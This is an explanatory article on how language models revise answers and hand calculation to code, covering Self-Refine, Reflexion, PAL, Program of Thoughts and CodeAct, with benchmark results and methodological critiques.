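# Self-Refine, Reflexion and program-aided prompting: how language models revise their answers and delegate work to code

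## What do these methods add to an ordinary prompt?

A large language model is software that continues a piece of text, called the prompt, which a user supplies. It works in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The model computes a probability for every token that could come next, the software picks one and adds it to the text, and the cycle repeats until the answer is complete. With an ordinary prompt, that first output is the final answer.

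Program-aided prompting (November 2022), Reflexion and Self-Refine (both March 2023) add steps after the model's first response. In program-aided prompting, the model writes a program, and separate software runs it to get the answer. Reflexion gives the model another attempt after a failure, along with a note on what went wrong. Self-Refine has the model criticise its own draft and rewrite it. None of the three retrains the model.

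### Examples, working and chance

A prompt can be just a question. In few-shot prompting, the prompt starts with a few solved examples so that the model continues the pattern. Researchers usually write one set of instructions and examples, called a fixed prompt, and reuse it for every question in a test.

The form of the examples in a prompt matters a good deal. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) asked a model how many apples a cafeteria has if it starts with 23, uses 20 and buys 6 more. When the example in the prompt gave only the answer, the model answered 27. When the same example also showed the working, the model wrote that 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, which is correct. Reasoning steps that a model writes before its final answer are called a chain of thought. When the model wrote its reasoning after the answer, or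 wrote a row of dots in place of the steps, accuracy was about the same as with bare answers.

Chance comes in when the software picks each token. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token. Sampling draws one at random according to the probabilities, so the same prompt can give a different answer each time. A setting called temperature, T, controls how random the draw is by raising each probability to the power 1/T and rescaling the results to sum to one. If two tokens have probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, the more probable one rises to about 0.94 at T = 0.5 and falls to about 0.67 at T = 2. As T approaches zero, sampling becomes greedy decoding.

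Self-consistency puts that randomness to use. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, sampled many chains of thought for the same question, threw away the reasoning and kept the most common final answer. With *m* sampled answers, the winner is

$$\arg\max_a \sum_{i=1}^{m} \mathbb{1}(a_i = a),$$

where the indicator counts 1 whenever sample *i* gave answer *a*. With 40 samples per question, PaLM-540B, a large Google model of the time, went from 56.5% to 74.4% on a set of school maths problems. The bet, as *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) explains it, is that right answers converge while wrong ones scatter. If a model makes the same mistake in most samples, the vote will return the mistake. The method also needs answers that can match exactly, so it suits a sum better than an essay.

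Wang and colleagues also tried weighting each vote by the probability the model had assigned to that output. This did no better than a plain count (74.1% against 74.4%), because the model assigned nearly the same probabilities to right and wrong solutions. A written critique might be a better form of self-assessment, but this result is an early reason to doubt that a model can easily tell its good answers from its bad ones.

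### What goes wrong in a single pass

A model that writes from left to right has no built-in way to go back and correct earlier mistakes. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, observed that once a solution goes wrong, it soon becomes unrecoverable.

Language models often get arithmetic problems wrong because of a small slip. Wei and colleagues read 50 chains of thought that had led LaMDA, a Google model, to wrong answers. Of these, 46% were almost correct, with only a calculation error, a mixed-up symbol or one missing step. The other 54% had serious failures of understanding or coherence, which a calculator would not fix. Gao, Madaan and colleagues (2022), who introduced program-aided prompting in *PAL*, replaced numbers in school maths problems with much larger ones and compared the model's reasoning on the two versions. In 16 of the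 25 cases they examined, the reasoning was nearly identical but the model got the arithmetic wrong.

On writing tasks, the model fails differently, by leaving things out. In *Self-Refine*, Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-4 for a single sentence containing up to 30 given concepts, and its one-pass coverage score was 15%. The task isn't conceptually hard, but with so many concepts to include, the model has many chances to omit one.

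With code, the trouble is that a plausible program may never have run. Austin, Odena and colleagues (2021), in *Program Synthesis with Large Language Models*, found that even their best models were generally unable to predict what a short program would output for a given input, so having those models read the code over was a poor substitute for executing it. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, showed how much execution can find. Codex, OpenAI's code-trained model, solved 28.8% of their problems with one sample each. With 100 samples each, at least one program was correct for 70.2% of the problems. Their measure, pass@k, is the chance that at least one of *k* samples passes every test. From *n* samples of which *c* pass, they estimate it as

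$$1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k},$$

which is one minus the chance that *k* samples picked from the *n* all fail.

Generating many samples helps only if there is a way to tell which one is correct. A further-trained version of Codex solved 77.5% of problems when the tests were used to choose among 100 samples, and 44.5% when the sample with the highest average token probability was chosen. Most of the gain from repeated attempts therefore depended on a check from outside the model.

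### The three methods side by side

In program-aided prompting, the examples in the prompt show the reasoning as short programs instead of the prose used in a chain of thought. In one example from Gao and colleagues, Olivia has $23 and buys five bagels at $3 each. The program stores the three numbers in variables with readable names, multiplies and subtracts to find how much money she has left, and assigns the result to the variable "answer". Given a new question, the model writes a program in the same style, and a Python interpreter runs it once. The interpreter's output is the final answer and does not go back to the model, so the method is more delegation than revision.

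*Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) splits the work between an actor, which attempts the task, and an evaluator, which scores the attempt. After a failure, the model writes a reflection, a short note on why the attempt failed and what to do next time, which is added to the prompt for the next attempt. Reflexion usually keeps only one to three notes, because prompts had tight length limits in 2023.

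Self-Refine has one model write a draft, criticise it and rewrite it, using a separate prompt for each step. Madaan and colleagues allowed up to four refinement rounds, each a critique followed by a rewrite. The prompt for each rewrite includes all the earlier drafts and critiques.

| Method | Source of feedback | What changes | What carries over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed prompt | None | Nothing | Nothing |
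| Program-aided prompting | None; the interpreter computes the answer | Who does the calculation | Nothing |
| Reflexion | An evaluator: tests, a rule, an answer key or a model | The next attempt at the same task | The latest reflections, usually one to three |
| Self-Refine | The same model | The current answer | Earlier drafts and critiques, for this input only |

All three methods use fixed instructions. Reflexion's instructions are the same on the third attempt as on the first, and only the notes below them change. Automatic prompt improvement instead rewrites the instructions once for all future inputs.

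The feedback column does not show the most important distinction, which is between internal and external feedback. Internal feedback comes only from the model's own judgement, and revision based on it alone is called intrinsic self-correction. External feedback carries information from outside the model, such as a test result, an error message, a search result or a remark from a person. Austin and colleagues had already tried human feedback in 2021, when short hints over four turns of dialogue raised the share of programming problems solved from 30% to 65%. Self-Refine in its basic form uses internal feedback. Reflexion can use either, and Shinn and colleagues present both as versions of one method, so a Reflexion score means little unless the reader knows which evaluator was used.

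An oracle label is a form of external feedback in which experimenters use the known correct answer to tell the model whether to keep revising. Self-Refine improved maths accuracy by at most 0.2 points across three models, but Madaan and colleagues report gains of 5% or more when an outside source could flag a wrong answer. Shinn and colleagues similarly checked answers to factual questions against the answer key between attempts. They told the model when its answer was wrong but never showed it the correct one. Someone with a real question has no answer key to consult. Unit tests are more realistic, since programmers often have tests before they have working code.

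### The tests that recur

Five benchmarks supply much of the evidence on these methods.

- GSM8K, from Cobbe and colleagues, has about 8,500 grade-school maths word problems that take two to eight steps of basic arithmetic.
- HumanEval, from Chen and colleagues, has 164 hand-written Python problems with an average of 7.7 unit tests each, and a program counts as correct only if it passes them all.
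- MBPP (Mostly Basic Programming Problems), from Austin and colleagues, has 974 short Python tasks for entry-level programmers, with three tests each.
- HotpotQA, by Yang, Qi and colleagues (2018), in *HotpotQA*, has about 113,000 questions that mostly require combining facts from two Wikipedia articles. One asks for the former band of the Mother Love Bone member who died just before the album "Apple" came out. One article identifies the singer Andrew Wood, and another names the band, Malfunkshun.
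- ALFWorld, by Shridhar, Yuan and colleagues (2020), in *ALFWorld*, is a simulated household that a program explores through typed commands, with six kinds of task, such as heating an object and putting it somewhere. A failed command returns only "Nothing happens". Reflexion's experiments used 134 of its tasks.

### When the plain prompt already contains reasoning

The original experiments compared each method with a model's single-pass output. That comparison has become harder to interpret, partly because models have changed. Developers train reasoning models, usually by reinforcement learning (rewarding outputs that reach correct answers), to write long reasoning before they answer. OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 were early examples. *A Survey on Test-Time Scaling in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes this approach from spending extra computation in parallel,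 as self-consistency does, and in sequence, as Self-Refine does. Training shapes how long a reasoning model's reasoning runs, and the model can check and revise its work within a single answer.

Telling a model not to reason does not reliably produce a baseline without reasoning. *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought* (Ariel, Hadad and colleagues, 2026) tested 29 open-weight models (whose parameters anyone can download) on every question under three conditions. The first asked for step-by-step reasoning, and the second asked for only the final answer. The third supplied the opening of the answer and cut the model off after 16 tokens, which left no room for working. When asked for only the final answer, models ran past 16 tokens in 43% of replies on GSM8K. Even when told to show no working under any circumstances, they answered at length a third of the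 time.

The choice of baseline can greatly change the measured gain. On competition maths, chain of thought raised the score of Qwen4-Max, a commercial model run with its reasoning mode off, by 2.7 points compared with simply asking it to answer without working, and by 16.0 points compared with forcing it to do so. Across the 29 models, switching baselines changed which model gained more in about one in five pairs.

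However, reply length overstates the amount of reasoning. A language model acting as judge found a real reasoning step in 63% of the long GSM8K replies, and most of the rest only added text such as a restatement of the question. By that estimate, roughly a quarter of all GSM8K replies contained actual reasoning. The forced answer is not a neutral baseline either, because starting a model's reply and cutting it short can change how some models respond.

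Lei, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Inertia*, found the same habit with different measures. With its thinking mode disabled, DeepSeek-V4-Flash still wrote out explicit inference in 99.9% of its replies to open-ended questions. Strict answer-only instructions raised compliance among five models from almost never to about 40% of the time, but lowered their accuracy by about 15 points, so the unrequested reasoning was apparently useful.

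This problem affects any method meant to improve on a first answer, because that answer may already contain some of the deliberation the method is supposed to add. It probably affects older results less than newer ones. Gao and colleagues, for instance, built their direct-answer baseline from examples that gave only the answers, and when Ariel and colleagues placed five such examples before a GSM8K question, the share of long replies fell from 43.7% to 4.0%.

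## How does program-aided prompting work?

In a chain-of-thought prompt, each solved example has a question, some working and an answer. Program-aided prompting turns the working into code and drops the answer. Write the questions as *x*, the working as *t* and the answers as *y*. A chain-of-thought prompt with *k* examples is then the string

$$x_1 t_1 y_1 \;\|\; x_2 t_2 y_2 \;\|\; \cdots \;\|\; x_k t_k y_k \;\|\; x_{\text{new}},$$

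where the bars join one piece of text to the next. The program-aided version is

$$x_1 t_1 \;\|\; x_2 t_2 \;\|\; \cdots \;\|\; x_k t_k \;\|\; x_{\text{new}}.$$

Because the examples stop at the program, so does the model's reply. Gao and colleagues named the method PAL, for Program-aided Language models.

### Writing the program and running it

PAL takes four steps:

1. A researcher prepares a fixed prompt for each benchmark. Gao and colleagues reused published chain-of-thought examples where they could and rewrote them as Python. Their maths prompt has eight.
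2. The new question goes at the end of the prompt.
3. The model writes a program in the style of the examples. Any reasoning in words goes into comments, which are lines starting with "#" that Python ignores.
4. A Python interpreter runs the program once and returns the final answer.

Olivia's bagel question is one of the eight maths examples. A program in the PAL style can work out how much money she has left in five lines:

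```python
money_at_start = 23
bagels_bought = 5
price_per_bagel = 3
total_cost = bagels_bought * price_per_bagel
answer = money_at_start - total_cost
```

The interpreter computes 23 − 5 × 3 = 23 − 15 = 8. The model stops after writing the code, so it doesn't have to produce the 15 or the 8.

Now give Olivia $7,304,518 instead. Only the first line changes:

```python
money_at_start = 7304518
```

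The interpreter returns 7,304,503. The other four lines stay the same because they refer to the amounts by name. A model working in words would have to write out the new result itself, and every extra digit is another chance to make a mistake.

The same approach works for questions that are not purely arithmetic. In one task used by Gao and colleagues, the goal is to count the vegetables in a list that also includes chairs, tables and fridges. The model decides which items are vegetables and writes a program that lists each one with its quantity, and the interpreter adds up the quantities.

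### Results with Codex

Gao and colleagues compared PAL with chain of thought and with direct answers on 13 tasks, using a version of Codex and greedy decoding for all three. Eight of the tasks were school maths. The other five came from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of tasks that were difficult for earlier models. The table shows the share of questions each method solved on eight of the 13 tasks.

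| Task | Direct answer | Chain of thought | PAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school maths) | 19.7% | 65.6% | 72.0% |
| GSM-Hard (GSM8K with large numbers) | 5.0% | 23.1% | 61.2% |
| MultiArith (simpler maths problems) | 44.0% | 95.9% | 99.2% |
| Coloured objects in a row | 75.7% | 86.3% | 95.1% |
| Penguins in a table | 71.1% | 79.2% | 93.3% |
| Dates | 49.9% | 64.8% | 76.2% |
| Object counting | 37.6% | 73.0% | 96.7% |
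| Repeating words to order | 81.3% | 68.8% | 90.6% |

The GSM8K result is an average over three orderings of the examples. The standard deviation across orderings was 0.16 points for PAL and 1.10 for chain of thought, so the order of the examples doesn't explain PAL's 6.4-point lead. The result in the last row is much less certain because that task has only 32 questions, and PAL answered seven more of them correctly than chain of thought did.

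Some of the gains have little to do with arithmetic. In one penguin question, the user deletes a penguin named Bernard from the table and asks how many penguins are under eight years old. The chain of thought mentioned the deletion but still counted Bernard, while the PAL program removed him from a list before counting. In a date question, a woman born on the last day of February 2001 turns 16, and the model has to give the date 24 hours later. Reasoning in words, it answered 29 February 2017, a date that does not exist. The PAL program used Python's calendar functions, which account for the length of February.

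Taking a majority vote over 40 samples per question, a method called self-consistency, narrows PAL's lead over chain of thought with Codex on GSM8K to 2.4 points (80.4% versus 78.0%). Voting can outweigh arithmetic slips that differ between samples, so it probably fixes some of the same errors as the interpreter, though the interpreter needs only one sample to fix them.

### What each part contributes

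Gao and colleagues also ran ablations, experiments that remove or change one part of a method to see what it contributes.

The most important experiment removed the interpreter. Each example in the prompt showed a program followed by its final answer, so Codex wrote a program and then predicted its output. Accuracy on GSM8K fell from 72.0% to 23.2%, only 3.5 points above direct answers, so writing code helped Codex very little unless something else ran it.

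That was a harsh test, because the model had to state the result straight after the program, with no space to trace the intermediate values. Newer models do far better when they have that space. *Evaluating Exact Output and Checkpoint-State Prediction in Real Programs* (2026) asked models to predict the output of Python and C++ programs, mostly from programming contests, without running them. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was right on 93.0% of shorter runs and 77.0% of longer ones with its reasoning set to high, but only 46.2% and 32.9% with reasoning at the minimum. Such a model could probably handle a five-line bagel program, so the 23.2% is weak evidence about current models. The drop on longer runs is still a good reason to use an interpreter, since a computer executes a thousand steps as reliably as five.

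A second group of ablations changed how the examples were written. Python doesn't care whether a variable is called "bagels" or "b", but the choice mattered a great deal to Codex:

| Program style in the examples | GSM8K |
|---|---|
| Meaningful variable names | 71.8% |
| Single letters, with a comment explaining each | 69.0% |
| Single letters, no comments | 59.0% |
| Whole calculation in one line | 47.8% |

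In the comparison of variable names, chain of thought, which reasons in plain words, scored 63.1%, higher than PAL with meaningless names. The interpreter runs a program equally well whatever its variables are called, so the model must have written worse programs when the names were meaningless. Meaningful names seem to help it keep track of what each number refers to. The one-line version, such as "5 + 2 + 2" for a question about toys, removes the intermediate steps as well as the names, so the model has to plan those steps without writing them down.

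PAL also needs a model that can code. Gao and colleagues tested it with three of OpenAI's general text models. The weakest, text-davinci-001, solved 8.6% of GSM8K problems with PAL and 26.5% with chain of thought. Its successor, text-davinci-002, solved 65.8% with PAL and 46.9% with chain of thought, and text-davinci-003 solved 69.8% and 65.3%.

### Large numbers and GSM-Hard

Gao and colleagues made GSM-Hard by replacing one number in each GSM8K test question with a random integer of up to seven digits. On the new version, accuracy fell by 42.5 points with chain of thought and by 10.8 points with PAL.

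Chain of thought may have collapsed because the model could not do the longer sums, or because the strange numbers confused its reasoning. Gao and colleagues found that in 16 of 25 cases the model's reasoning was nearly identical with the original and the larger numbers, which points to arithmetic as the main failure. In one of those cases, a bag has a 5% discount, and the model wrote both times that the buyer pays 95% of the price. It correctly took 95% of $140 as $133, but for a bag priced at about $3,921,772 it answered about $3,730,654, which is some $5,000 too high. PAL hands this arithmetic to the interpreter. Putting large numbers in the chain-of-thought prompt itself barely helped, raising accuracy on GSM-Hard from 23.3% to 23.8%.

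Because the sample is small, a share of 16 in 25 is compatible with a true figure from about 45% to 80%. Shrestha, Kim and Ross (2025), in *Mathematical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tested the same point on a larger scale. They turned 100 GSM8K questions into templates and generated 5,000 variants at each of six number sizes, up to seven digits. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, then translated every wrong solution into Python, keeping any flaws. If the program gave the right answer, the reasoning was sound and the error was a miscalculation or a miscopied number. If the program also gave a wrong answer, the logic was wrong. A manual check of 200 classifications found 197 correct.

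For GPT-3.5 Turbo, calculation and copying errors rose from 0.5% of answers with small numbers to 38.6% with seven-digit ones, while logical errors rose only from 13.5% to 17.3%. This supports Gao and colleagues' conclusion, but larger numbers also made the reasoning worse, by about 14 percentage points in the worst case, Google's small Gemma 2 2B model. An interpreter cannot fix those reasoning errors.

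Newer models also make fewer arithmetic errors. GPT-4o made calculation or copying errors in 5.2% of its seven-digit answers. o3-mini, an early reasoning model, made no more than two errors in 100 answers at any size.

For small models, writing code still helps with large numbers. Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, tested eight open-weight models on variants of GSM8K questions. When the prompt asked for reasoning in words, larger numbers significantly lowered the accuracy of four to six of the eight models, depending on the wording. When it asked for a Python function, they found no significant effect on any model.

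A weakness of GSM-Hard is that about 96% of its answer key comes from PAL, the method under test. Working out all 1,319 new answers by hand was impractical, so Gao and colleagues reused PAL's programs. For the 71% of GSM8K questions that PAL had already solved, they put the new number into its program and ran it again. For the others, they sampled more programs until one gave the correct original answer, and they worked out the last 50 by hand. They checked 25 of the programs and found them all correct, but this check did not show whether the new questions still made sense.

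Many random numbers produce nonsense. If the seven-digit number had replaced the price of Olivia's bagels, she would finish with minus $36,522,567. *MARIO* (Liao, Luo and colleagues, 2024) reports similar cases in GSM-Hard. One question describes a farm with a total of 3,016,226 chickens and cows that have 70 legs between them. The answer key gives 6,032,417 chickens, which would require about minus three million cows. In another question, the total number of Pokémon caught changed to 780,786, but the program behind the key kept the old total of 339 and returned the old answer.

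Liao and colleagues advised researchers not to use GSM-Hard until someone repairs it. They had a stake in this, since their own model scored 50.0% on it against PAL's 61.2%. They also gave examples of the flaws without counting them. The flaws make the absolute scores unreliable, but they probably do not explain most of PAL's 38-point lead, because Shrestha and colleagues ruled out negative and fractional answers in their questions and still saw GPT-3.5 Turbo's arithmetic fail.

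### Program of Thoughts

*Program of Thoughts Prompting* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2022) appeared in the same month as PAL and proposed almost the same idea. Its prompts also pair questions with short Python programs, and an interpreter does the calculation. *Neuro-Symbolic Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a survey, treats the two as the representative program-aided methods.

Program of Thoughts makes more use of algebra. Its programs can declare an unknown quantity and pass an equation to SymPy, a Python library that solves equations symbolically. One of the examples in the prompt asks for the interest rate at which compound interest on 5,000 rupees over two years exceeds simple interest by 72. The program defines the rate as an unknown *r*, writes an expression for the final sum under each kind of interest, and asks SymPy to solve

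$$5000(1+r)^2 - 5000(1+2r) = 72.$$

The left side simplifies to 5000*r*², so *r* is 0.12, or 12%. The model has to set up the equation but does not have to solve it.

Loops are another reason to use code. Suppose a problem takes 50 successive additions and a model gets each one right 90% of the time. The chance that all 50 are right is 0.9^50, or about 0.5%. A program can do the same additions in a few lines with a loop.

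The interpreter's output can also go back to the model. Some questions on AQuA, a set of multiple-choice algebra problems, need a final step that is awkward to write as code. In one, two trains meet 2.05 hours after 11 a.m., and the answer options are clock times. The program calculates 2.05, and the model then converts it to 1:03 p.m. with ordinary chain of thought. Gao and colleagues could have run PAL's programs piece by piece and returned the results to the model, but for simplicity they ran each program once, at the end.

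Program of Thoughts also works from an instruction alone, without examples. The model then tended to write its reasoning in comments and neglect the code, so Chen and colleagues slightly lowered the probability of the "#" character. With this change, Program of Thoughts solved 57.0% of GSM8K questions, compared with 40.5% for chain of thought without examples. The choice of model may explain part of the gap, because the chain-of-thought score comes from OpenAI's GPT-3 and Chen and colleagues ran most of their own tests on Codex.

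With Codex and a few examples, Program of Thoughts scored close to PAL, with 71.6% on GSM8K and 61.8% on GSM-Hard. It was about six points ahead on two other maths sets, but the prompts may account for that, because Chen and colleagues tuned their choice of examples for each benchmark, whereas Gao and colleagues kept the ones that earlier researchers had used. When Chen and colleagues drew just two examples at random from a pool of 20, accuracy varied by as much as seven points between draws.

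Chen and colleagues' ablations agree with the PAL ones. Renaming the variables to *a*, *b* and *c* cut GSM8K accuracy from 71.6% to 60.2%, and asking for a single equation cut it to 45.8%. Leaving the reasoning in words and correcting its arithmetic with a calculator raised chain-of-thought accuracy only from 63.1% to 65.4%. Chen and colleagues attribute this small gain to the rigid rules for extracting calculations from the text, which miss many of them.

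The biggest gains came on questions about company accounts, where the numbers often run into the millions. On FinQA, a set of such questions, Codex scored 64.5% with programs and 40.4% with chain of thought, even though the scoring forgave small rounding errors in the chain-of-thought answers. Majority voting raised the chain-of-thought score only to 44.4%. If the model rarely gets a long sum right, the correct answer is unlikely to win the vote. GPT-4 gained less from programs on most of the maths sets, but on FinQA it still scored 74.0% with programs and 58.2% with chain of thought.

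### Exact for the program the model wrote

Gao and colleagues describe PAL's final answer as "guaranteed to be accurate, given the correctly predicted programmatic steps". That is a large condition, because the interpreter computes exactly what the program specifies and has no access to the question. If the model read "five bagels for $3 each" as five bagels for $3 in total, the program would subtract 3 from 23 and return 20 without an error or warning.

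Even one of the examples in the Program of Thoughts prompt contains a program with correct arithmetic but the wrong stopping rule. Carlos spends $90 planting a lemon tree. Each year he sells seven lemons at $1.50 each and pays $3 for upkeep, and the question is how many years will pass before he starts earning money. The program subtracts $7.50 from the remaining cost each year, stops when the cost reaches zero, and returns 12. After 12 years Carlos has only broken even, so he first makes money in the 13th year and the answer should be 13.

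Chen and colleagues examined 198 answers marked wrong when they tested their method on numerical questions about financial reports. In 47% of them, the program had the right calculation but the wrong input, such as a figure from the wrong place in the report. In 33%, the inputs were right but the calculation was wrong, and 15% had both problems. The researchers judged the remaining 5% to be correct. An interpreter would not have caught the errors in the other answers, because they were already in the programs.

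A program gives exact results only if it is written to use exact arithmetic. Python normally stores a square root as a rounded number. In one example from Liao and colleagues, the model first calculated a circle's radius as 3.2015621187164243, then rewrote the program to use symbolic math and got the exact area, 41π/4.

When a program crashes, later systems return the error message to the model so that it can repair the code. But if the model has misread the question, the program runs without an error message. Some questions are also hard to translate into code, and Chen and colleagues expected their method to be a poor choice for common-sense reasoning. Chain of Code, a later method covered by the 2025 survey, runs the lines that the interpreter can execute and has the model work out the rest.

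Running code written by a model is also riskier than having it write a chain of thought, because a program can delete files. Chen and colleagues stopped their programs from importing any additional modules, but acknowledged that such a blunt restriction might cause problems on other tasks.

Liao and colleagues tried to guard against nonsensical results by training a model to alternate between text and code, with the code's output fed back to the model before it continued. On the farm question, the model computed the negative number of animals, wrote that this was impossible, and eventually answered "None", which GSM-Hard counts as wrong.

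## When does code beat reasoning in words?

Running a program helps most when answering a question mainly requires many exact steps, and least when the hard part is deciding what the question means or when the answer depends on a fact the model doesn't have.

| Kind of task | Example | What suits it |
|---|---|---|
| Exact computation | The monthly payment on a 25-year mortgage | Code |
| Counting | How many times "shall" appears in a long contract | Code |
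| Search | Making 87 from the numbers 1 to 10, using each once | Code |
| Simulation | Where a robot ends up after 5,000 recorded moves | Code |
| Judgement | Which of two apologies sounds more sincere | Words |
| Ambiguous language | Which day a colleague means by "next Friday" | Words |
| Missing facts | A town's total water use, when the model doesn't know its population | Neither, without a search or a document |

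Real questions often need both judgement and exact calculation. Counting the complaints about late delivery in 3,000 emails, for example, requires judging each email and tallying the results exactly.

### Writing code and running it

When Gao and colleagues took away PAL's interpreter, accuracy collapsed, but Codex had no room to work through its program before answering. Tong, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Is Code Better Than Language for Algorithmic Reasoning?*, gave models that room. Six models attempted 1,113 problems from 40 algorithmic tasks, such as arithmetic, shortest paths and scheduling, in three ways:

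- Reasoning in words, without code: 17.2% correct.
- Writing a Python program and tracing it in words: 17.4% correct.
- Running that same program in Python: 48.8% correct.

Writing code made almost no difference by itself. To see where the gain from running it comes from, let *C* be the event that the program gives the right answer when run. Let *e* be the chance that the model slips while tracing a correct program, and *r* the chance that it reaches the right answer while tracing a faulty one. Then

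$$\text{accuracy}_{\text{run}} - \text{accuracy}_{\text{traced}} = P(C)\,e - P(\text{not } C)\,r.$$

Across the 40 tasks, the models spoiled correct programs about 20 times as often as they rescued faulty ones (33.1 versus 1.6 percentage points).

All three methods scored zero on 68 of the benchmark's problems, which involved sorting, scheduling and similar tasks, although a program that sorts a list is one of the easiest to write. This suggests a fault in the questions or the marking, which would lower all three methods' overall scores but would not explain the gap between them.

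The gap between code and words may also be smaller for stronger models. On a subset of 350 problems, GPT-5.4 solved 42.6% in words and 54.0% by running code. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 174 problems in words (52.7% of 330 answers) and 107 with code (77.5% of 138 answers). These two percentages aren't comparable because they cover such different numbers of answers.

### Ordinary models with code against reasoning models

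Reasoning models are expensive to train. Zhang, Colas and colleagues (2025), in *Code-Enabled Language Models Can Outperform Reasoning Models on Diverse Tasks*, tried a cheaper route. Their method, CodeAdapt, lets an ordinary model alternate between reasoning in words and running Python for up to ten turns. It also gives the model two worked examples, which come from the model's own attempts at five practice problems per task:

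1. The model attempts each problem six times, with one retry if an attempt falls short of full marks.
2. The three best solutions to each problem take turns as the worked example while the model attempts the other four problems.
3. The two solutions that help most, from two different problems, go into the prompt for the real test.

This takes about 90 runs per task and produces a fixed prompt for each one. Preparing a model for all eight tasks cost less than $25.

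The researchers compared four ordinary models with reasoning models from the same developers: DeepSeek V3 with R1, Gemini 2.0 Flash with Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite Thinking, the Instruct version of Qwen 3 30B with its Thinking version, and Qwen 2.5 Coder 32B with QwQ 32B. The table shows average scores across the four pairs. All the scores are accuracies except the word-association score, which measures how different the chosen words are.

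| Task | Ordinary model, words only | Code, no examples | Code with examples | Reasoning model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following detailed instructions (IFBench) | 35.2 | 41.1 | 50.3 | 42.1 |
| Writing under strict constraints (Collie) | 26.5 | 41.9 | 53.6 | 39.5 |
| Reading comprehension (MuSR) | 56.2 | 48.9 | 62.8 | 53.7 |
| Choosing unrelated words | 76.1 | 73.8 | 83.9 | 75.9 |
| Correcting typos | 52.3 | 46.9 | 70.2 | 57.8 |
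| Reaching a target number (Countdown) | 39.7 | 31.3 | 89.5 | 81.6 |
| Competition maths (AIME) | 35.0 | 47.9 | 48.8 | 71.8 |
| Logic puzzles | 51.2 | 54.5 | 72.7 | 72.8 |
| Average | 46.6 | 48.3 | 66.5 | 61.9 |

Access to code raised the average by less than two points when the model had no examples, and it lowered the score on four tasks. One of them was Countdown, a search problem that looks well suited to a program. Models often failed to write a good search program until they had seen an example.

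The examples alone don't explain the gains either. DeepSeek V3 averaged 44.7 when reasoning in words, 50.1 when reasoning in words with examples chosen the same way, and 70.1 with both code and examples.

CodeAdapt beat the reasoning model in three of the four pairs, but the Thinking version of Qwen 3 stayed ahead. The reported gain of "up to 22.9%" is relative. DeepSeek V3 with CodeAdapt scored 67.2 against R1's 54.7, a lead of 12.5 points. Those averages weight each task by its number of problems, and over half the problems test instruction following or constrained writing. With the eight tasks weighted equally, the lead is about eight points.

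The reasoning models had neither an interpreter nor worked examples, and both might have helped them. The study shows that an ordinary model with simple additions like these can match a reasoning model on many tasks, but not that reasoning training is unnecessary. On competition maths, the reasoning models were 23 points ahead.

CodeAdapt used fewer output tokens than the reasoning models, from 10% fewer for Qwen 3 to 81% fewer for Gemini, and took 16% to 47% less time. The token figures exclude input. A model that works in several turns processes the earlier messages again each turn, so the cost saving is probably smaller.

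### When tokens run short

Su, Purushothaman and colleagues (2026), in *Broken Chains*, compared reasoning in code with reasoning in words under token limits. They had GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Grok 4.1 solve competition maths problems using only code, only comments in ordinary language, a mixture of the two, normal chain of thought, or no written reasoning. For each model and format, they measured how many tokens the model used without a limit, then allowed it 70%, 50%, 30% or 10% of that number.

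Gemini had the clearest difference between formats. With half its usual tokens, it solved 47% of the problems in code and none in comments. With 30% of its usual tokens, it solved 43% in code and again none in comments, while Grok, also at 30%, solved 90% in both formats. With half its usual tokens, DeepSeek solved 53% of problems by answering directly and 17% with chain of thought that ran out of room.

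Su and colleagues suggest that code can still work when it is cut short because even half a loop shows what the program is meant to do. But they took the answers in the code condition from program output, and half a program usually doesn't run. A simpler explanation is that the successful programs were short enough to be written in full.

The limits were also equal only as percentages. If a model normally writes 1,000 tokens of code or 4,000 of comments, a 30% limit allows 300 tokens of code but 1,200 of comments. Su and colleagues don't state how many problems they used, but all their scores under the limits are consistent with a test of 30 problems. At that size, Gemini's gap of 43% to 0% is still too large to be chance, but a ten-point gap is a difference of only three problems.

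### From one program to a loop

PAL stops after running one program, but later systems return the output to the model so that it can continue. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Computational Thinking Reasoning in Large Language Models*, trained a model to work this way:

1. The model reasons in words until it writes a block of code.
2. At the end of the block, the surrounding software pauses the model and runs the code.
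3. The software adds the output to the text, or the last line of the error message if the code crashed.
4. The model continues from there and can write more code, until it marks its reasoning as finished and gives an answer.

Variables and functions stay in memory between blocks, so the model can load data in one block and analyse it in the next. In the first stage of training, the researchers excluded the interpreter's output from the text the model learned to predict, so it learned to write and use code without also learning to guess the results.

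This loop lets a model use code to revise its answers as well as to delegate work. In an example from Zhang, Colas and colleagues, a model had to write a paragraph of four sentences, each ending with a particular word. It wrote a draft, used code to check the endings, found a mistake and corrected it. The check provides external feedback, but only on what the model's code tests.

### Code as an agent's action

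An agent is a language model that works towards a goal by taking actions, such as searching a website or editing a file, and reading the results. Many agents request one action at a time in JSON, a structured text format. To find the cheapest flight over 12 dates, such an agent might make 12 requests and compare the prices itself. *Executable Code Actions Elicit Better LLM Agents* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) proposed CodeAct, in which every action is a piece of Python. One action can loop over all 12 dates, store the prices and pick the lowest.

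"Executable Code Actions Elicit Better LLM Agents" compared actions written as code, JSON and plain text. It tested 17 models on 82 tasks that usually need several tools, with a limit of ten turns. For 12 of the models, code had the highest success rate or tied for it. The strongest model, a version of GPT-4, solved 74.4% of the tasks with code, 53.7% with plain text and 52.4% with JSON. It needed 5.5 turns on average with code and more than seven with either alternative. Weak models gained little from code, and several solved almost nothing in any format.

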